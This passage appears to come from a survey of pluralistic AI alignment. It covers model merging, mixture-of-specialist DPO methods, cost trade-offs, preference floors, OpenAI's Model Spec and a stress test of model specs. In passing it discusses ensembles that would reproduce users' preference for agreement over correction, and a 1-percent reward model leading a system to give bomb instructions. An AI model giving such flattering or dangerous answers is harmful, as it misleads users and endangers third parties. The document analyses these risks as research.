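4. For each branch, find the merge that does best on its objective without doing too badly on the others. Use that merge's weights to set the branch's next mix of data.
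5. Repeat from step 1.

Suppose one branch first trains only on mathematics and another only on code. If the best merge for mathematics gives them weights of 80 and 20 percent, the next mathematics branch will train on 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent code. If the code branch gets the opposite mix and the next round selects the same weights, the share of mathematics in the mathematics branch's data falls to 68 percent. Each new mix is a weighted average of the old ones, so the branches' data can never become more different.

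Step 4 relies on earlier work which found that, for small changes, merging models approximates training one model on mixed data. This helps in finding a good mix, but it is a concern when preferences conflict. If the approximation holds, merging a model specialized in concise answers with one specialized in detailed answers resembles training a single model on both groups' answers.

Kim and colleagues report that the full method had the highest average score on both models they tested. On the two models, it took 70 and 75 percent as much training as the original single-objective specialists. Those figures exclude the search, which requires testing many merges.

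In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained with each method for three passes through the data. They transferred the data mixes and merging weights they had found to a model with half a billion parameters.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge single-objective specialists equally | 37.0 | 27.8 | 37.7 | 34.1 |
| Train one model on equally mixed data | 32.4 | 24.1 | 43.6 | 33.4 |
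| Transferred method | 32.0 | 34.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 |

In this comparison, the single model had an equal training budget, and the merging method beat its average by about four points. But the single model was trained on equal shares of each kind of data, while the merging method benefited from a search on a larger model. Choosing the single model's data mix with similar care would show how much of the improvement came from merging. The single-objective specialists still produced the best mathematics score.

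### Training specialists and their weights together

These methods assume that developers know which data belong to which specialist. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the specialists and which comparisons belong to each together, much as expectation-maximization does for a mixture of reward models.

Let w_k be the weight of specialist k, and let p_k be the probability that its implicit reward gives to the recorded choice. The probability of the choice is Σ_k w_k · p_k. The logarithm of this sum links all the specialists, so the paper replaces it with a lower bound:

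log(Σ_k w_k · p_k) ≥ Σ_k q_k · log p_k − KL(q ‖ w)

Here q_k is the share of the comparison assigned to specialist k, and the KL term measures how far these shares are from the current weights. Suppose both specialists have a weight of one half, and an annotator has chosen the shorter answer. The concise specialist gives that choice a probability of 0.9 and the detailed one 0.2, so its overall probability is 0.55 and its log probability is −0.60. Assigning the comparison equally gives a bound of −0.86. Assigning 82 percent of it to the concise specialist and the rest to the detailed one raises the bound to −0.60, equal to the log probability.

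Training then repeats the steps of expectation-maximization, with specialists in place of reward models. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO calculates them from the prompt with a small gating network like MiCRo's router. The gating network could also use information about the user.

The paper's policy objective gives the specialists less reason to differ than one might expect. It combines their rewards into r = log(Σ_k w_k · exp(r_k)) and then derives an adjusted reward for each specialist:

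adjusted reward of k = r_k − log(q′_k / w_k), where q′_k = w_k · exp(r_k) / Σ_j w_j · exp(r_j)

Substituting the second expression into the first cancels r_k and leaves r, so every specialist has the same adjusted reward. If they also share a starting policy, they have the same best policy, and any differences between them must come from training that does not reach it.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews, and automatic scores for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar determined the preferences. The specialists were three final layers, or heads, on a shared model. They separated only slightly. The average shares ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, where one third would mean no separation. The heads' reviews still differed noticeably:

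| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, heads combined | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| First head alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Second head alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Third head alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |

The combined heads beat DPO on sentiment and grammar but scored lower on informativeness than DPO or any single head. If the system had picked one head at random for each review, its informativeness would have been about 0.38, the average of the three heads' scores. The actual score of 0.326 suggests that it mixed the heads within each review, so, as in the running example, the result was not an average of the specialists' answers.

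The first head, which is a single policy, was more informative and grammatical than the DPO policy and had about the same sentiment. DPO's lower scores therefore don't show that a single policy can't satisfy these criteria. It is also unclear from the experiment whether DPO had an equal training budget.

A version with three complete copies of GPT-2 scored 0.664 for sentiment and 0.350 for informativeness. The informativeness score was again below DPO's. The paper reports this version's grammar score as 0.465 in one place and 0.232 in another, and the second figure is more consistent with the other results.

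Bohne and colleagues tested MoE-DPO on movie and book reviews. Compared with DPO, it raised sentiment scores from 0.603 to 0.639 for movies and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. The gating network started with a classifier that identified the review type correctly only about 65 percent of the time. Training the gating network along with the heads made almost no difference for movies but raised the score for books from 0.709 to 0.734. The target was positive sentiment for both types of review, so the experiment tested whether the method could handle two subjects, not whether it could serve people who want opposite things.

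### Populations of models and rare preferences

Developers don't have to fix the number of specialists in advance. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) proposes EvoPref, which evolves a population of adapters for several objectives at once. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters for a shared language model, so a population of them takes far less memory than a population of complete models.

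EvoPref measures diversity by dividing behavior into 75 categories and counting how many the population of models covers. This can show whether the models have all converged on one style, but a population could cover a category with answers that nobody prefers. Even with high coverage, developers would still need to route each user to a suitable adapter.

Robust Preference Selection, a method from 2025, is for preferences that the training data covered poorly. It generates answers for several preferences close to the one a user has requested, then selects the answer that best fits the original request, without training a new specialist. If a model has seen many requests for very short and fairly short answers but few for anything in between, answers to the neighboring requests may include a good one. The method has to generate several answers for every one the user sees. It also depends on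 a score that remains reliable for rare preferences, and a shortage of data can make the score unreliable too.

### What specialists cost

The methods require similar training but differ in what happens afterward. For K groups or objectives, the main costs are:

| Method | Training | Cost of each answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | K specialists and usually a router | One specialist | The router picks the wrong specialist |
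| Random draw | K specialists | One specialist | Repeated questions get inconsistent answers |
| Mixing next-token probabilities | K specialists | All K specialists at every token | The mix suits nobody or loses a skill |
| Averaging parameters | K specialists | One merged model | The merged model is worse than its components |

A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so ten complete specialists would take 140 gigabytes. If the specialists were adapters with 1 percent as many parameters as the model, all ten and the shared model would take about 15 gigabytes. Routing and random draws need all the specialists to be available, but only one has to run. Mixing probabilities takes more computation, because the system has to calculate every specialist's next-token probabilities.

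Drawing a specialist at random for each request can produce inconsistent answers. If developers draw from two specialists with weights of 80 and 20 percent, two requests go to different specialists 32 percent of the time. They could instead draw one specialist for each user and keep it, which would make the answers consistent, but a user who got the wrong specialist would then get it for every request.

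Dividing the data may hurt small groups most. If everyone judges the same number of comparisons, a group that makes up 2 percent of the annotators contributes about 200 to a dataset of 10,000. A specialist trained on only those 200 may predict the group's choices worse than a model trained on everybody's, particularly for the many qualities on which people agree. Sharing most of the parameters or adding other groups' data can help, but both make the specialist less separate from the shared model. Developers can test whether a specialist is worthwhile by comparing it with the shared model on choices by that group that neither model has trained on. However, setting those comparisons aside leaves even fewer for training.

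## Which conflicts should be settled rather than represented

A specialist model can match a group's preferences perfectly and still give answers that nobody should get. Most pluralistic methods assume that when people disagree, a model should reflect the disagreement. This is a moral claim, so better statistics can't establish it.

A model can also reflect disagreement in different ways. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want many more, 30 percent want more with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change. Under Overton pluralism, the model gives one answer that covers all the positions people seriously hold. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective the user specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, it gives the three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent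 of the time.

### A floor under preferences

Kazeev and Phan argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) that some objectives should form a floor that no preference can override. They cite a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that matched world opinion would therefore endorse hitting children in about three answers out of ten.

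Their floor consists of one objective, competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and three constraints on how the model pursues it: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so a lie could improve their health. Treating honesty as a constraint rules out that lie however large the benefit, whereas a weighted sum would permit it if the benefit were large enough. The model can still choose its emphasis carefully, as an honest doctor would. When no answer satisfies all the constraints, the model refuses.

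Kazeev and Phan chose these four standards because developers can check each against something other than approval: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty by whether the model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing such standards is also part of a cultural tradition.

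A bigger problem is that this floor doesn't clearly exclude the views that motivate it. Hitting children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, and no benchmark can show that it is morally wrong. A model would have to report the evidence of harm, but a parent who knows that evidence and still considers the punishment justified has made no factual error. Similarly, 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity, and a government could enforce such a law predictably. Kazeev and Phan do not require obedience to every statute, but ruling out support for these laws would take a principle outside their four, such as equal rights.

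### Preferences as evidence of values

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to any method that starts from votes. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a recorded choice leaves out. Two annotators may both pick a polite answer, one because politeness matters to them and the other because they think a company's chatbot ought to be polite.

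Using a reward function also assumes that people can compare any two answers. Suppose an annotator can't decide between a frank answer and a kind one. If they considered the two equally good, they would prefer a slightly clearer version of the frank answer to the kind one. But if they are torn between frankness and kindness, they may still be undecided. No single reward function can represent this exactly, because it would have to score the two original answers equally and score the clearer version above the frank answer but not above the kind one.

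Using several reward models solves part of this problem, since one can score frankness and another kindness. But it doesn't help when people's choices conflict with what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan note that people say they want accurate answers, yet reward agreement more reliably than correction. An ensemble that matched every vote share would reproduce this preference for agreement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected by each system negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and align the system with them. They offer this as a research agenda, not a tested method. Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as the target of alignment, but they worry that people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. That concern is fair for any such procedure, but minimum standards set without negotiation give no say to the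 people who reject them.

### Echo chambers and extreme rewards

Giving people models that share their views could also create echo chambers, in which they rarely hear a good argument against what they believe. Halpern and colleagues mention this risk in their 2025 paper as one reason to use a few reward models instead of one per person. They don't test whether this helps, and it may not. In a country with two political camps, two reward models are enough to give each camp one that agrees with it.

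How the system uses its reward models probably matters more than their number. Halpern and colleagues describe one mode that selects the policy closest to the user's declared preference, which could produce an echo chamber. In another, the system queries every policy and either shows the answers side by side or combines them into a consensus statement, so users see views they didn't ask for.

The same paper proposes dealing with extreme views by removing the rewards that disagree most with the population. But if most people approve of a harmful practice, this method is more likely to remove the reward that opposes it.

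The two sides' positions overlap. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralistic frameworks already exclude hateful or unreasonable answers, and they also want models to adapt to legitimate differences in values. The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers should start with limits on acceptable answers or with people's preferences.

### Three test cases

Tone is the easiest case for representing preferences. In the story-feedback example, some people wanted blunt criticism and others wanted encouragement, and a system that lets each user choose can satisfy both. Kazeev and Phan also leave tone to the user. Whatever the tone, the feedback must be honest. If the model judges the story to be weak, it can begin with what works and phrase its criticism gently, but calling the story excellent would be a lie, no matter how many annotators like such answers.

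A contested moral question is harder. Suppose a parent asks whether it is wrong to smack a child. Under distributional pluralism, the verdict would depend on a random draw, which is a poor way to give moral advice. Under steerable pluralism, a parent who asked for an answer from their own perspective would mostly hear what they already believe. It seems better to set out the main positions and the reasons for them. The answer should also report the evidence of harm as evidence, not opinion. Someone still has to decide which positions are reasonable enough to include, so even this answer settles part of the conflict.

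All three kinds of pluralism fail when a user asks for dangerous help. Suppose 1 percent of the weight in an ensemble belongs to a reward model that favors giving instructions for a bomb. If the system draws a policy at random for each request, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting the instructions at least once. Presenting all the views would include the instructions every time, and letting users choose would give them to the people who want them. Max-min training could favor giving the instructions if those people were the worst-served group. Refusing other requests doesn't undo the harm from one detailed answer, and the potential victims have no part in the conversation.

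Removing outliers doesn't reliably prevent dangerous answers, because the outlier score averages disagreement over all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reward model that rewards terrible answers to those prompts but is reasonable on the rest raises its score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The four-part floor isn't enough either, since some harmful information is lawful and accurate. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers need separate safety limits for such cases.

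### Settling conflicts by written priorities

Developers can write these limits down. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root: fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or the user's age.
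3. Developer: instructions from companies that build on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it, and defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

Higher levels override lower ones, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

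OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) applies this ranking to cases similar to those above. A hard rule forbids helping with a bomb, so the model should refuse. If a user asks the model to insult them in fun, it should generally comply, because the rule against abuse ranks below the request. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so the model shouldn't drop them just because the user seems to want something else.

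OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The revision has five central values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and act with care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, faithfulness to human intent is the foundation for the framework.

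The revision treats tone and opinion differently. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that answers can adapt to each user. But the model should take a particular side only if a user or developer explicitly asks, not because it infers that the person wants to hear it. This only partly guards against echo chambers, since users can still request a partisan assistant.

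The Model Spec's levels of authority mostly rank instructions by their source and rules by how firmly OpenAI holds them. They settle a conflict between a user and a safety rule but help less when two principles have the same rank. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the revised spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

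Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses a written set of principles called a constitution. Such principles don't necessarily replace preference comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a model judges answers by the principles, and its judgments guide the training. If two principles favor different answers, the judging model has to settle the conflict.

### A stress test of written rules

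Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts on a large scale:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. For each pair, one of three language models wrote a user request that made it hard to honor both values.
3. The language models also wrote versions in which the user leaned toward one of the values. After filtering, over 410,000 requests remained.
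4. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
5. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), which the researchers used to classify the answers.

A user about to face a company's board asked for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve IT costs. Writing it as asked conflicts with the interests of the business.

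The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores across models, taking the larger of the figures for the two values. They counted 1.5 or more as high. The standard deviation is 1.5 when half the models strongly favor a value and the other half are neutral. In a varied set of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

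Companies may want different behavior, so differences between them don't show that anyone's rules are faulty. A better test compares five OpenAI models with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. The table counts an answer as failing if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models pass | Some pass, some fail | All five fail |
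|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided the twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

The researchers regard failure by all five models as a sign of a problem in the rules, particularly when the models tried different approaches. In one type of case, refusing violated the principle of assuming good intentions, while complying violated a safety principle. But even among requests that divided OpenAI's models, about 95 percent had at least one answer that passed. Outright contradictions therefore seem much less common than rules that models apply inconsistently. Some unanimous failures may also come from training flaws that all five models share.

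The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. Pairs of judges reached the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it for leaving out established science. The Model Spec required accuracy, but the judges had to decide whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

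Answers can also differ widely and still comply. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. All the answers passed, though some only refused and others also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because language models wrote the requests to be difficult. OpenAI has also revised the rules since then. In March 2026 it reported broad improvements in compliance on its own tests, although part of the gain came from measuring older models against newer rules.

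On this evidence, written rules settle some conflicts and leave others to the people who write the rules and the judges who interpret them, instead of to annotators' votes. One advantage is that anyone can read a rule and object to it, whereas the trade-offs inside a reward model are hard to find even for its developers.

### Who decides

Developers who train on pooled votes decide whose preferences count when they recruit annotators. A mixture fitted to the same votes reflects that decision in its group shares. If developers define the groups, they also decide which errors stay hidden, since a model can match the overall vote shares and still predict each group's votes badly. Smaller groups would reveal more of these errors but, as Wu and Bodhwani note, each might have far fewer respondents.

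Letting users set the weights gives them more control, but only within the developer's limits. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They argue that benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But somebody has to choose the benchmarks. Advice about education, for instance, could be scored by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. Kazeev and Phan would let the user's goal determine the measure, but then the definition of competence again depends on preferences.

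Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and representatives of several departments approve the final text. The company has changed the document in response to public feedback, but outsiders don't have a vote. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality very broadly. It still makes narrower moral judgments whenever it decides which rules belong at the root level.

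Asking the public to write the principles doesn't remove the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, which gathered input from 1,002 people and found that different groups prioritized conflicting values.
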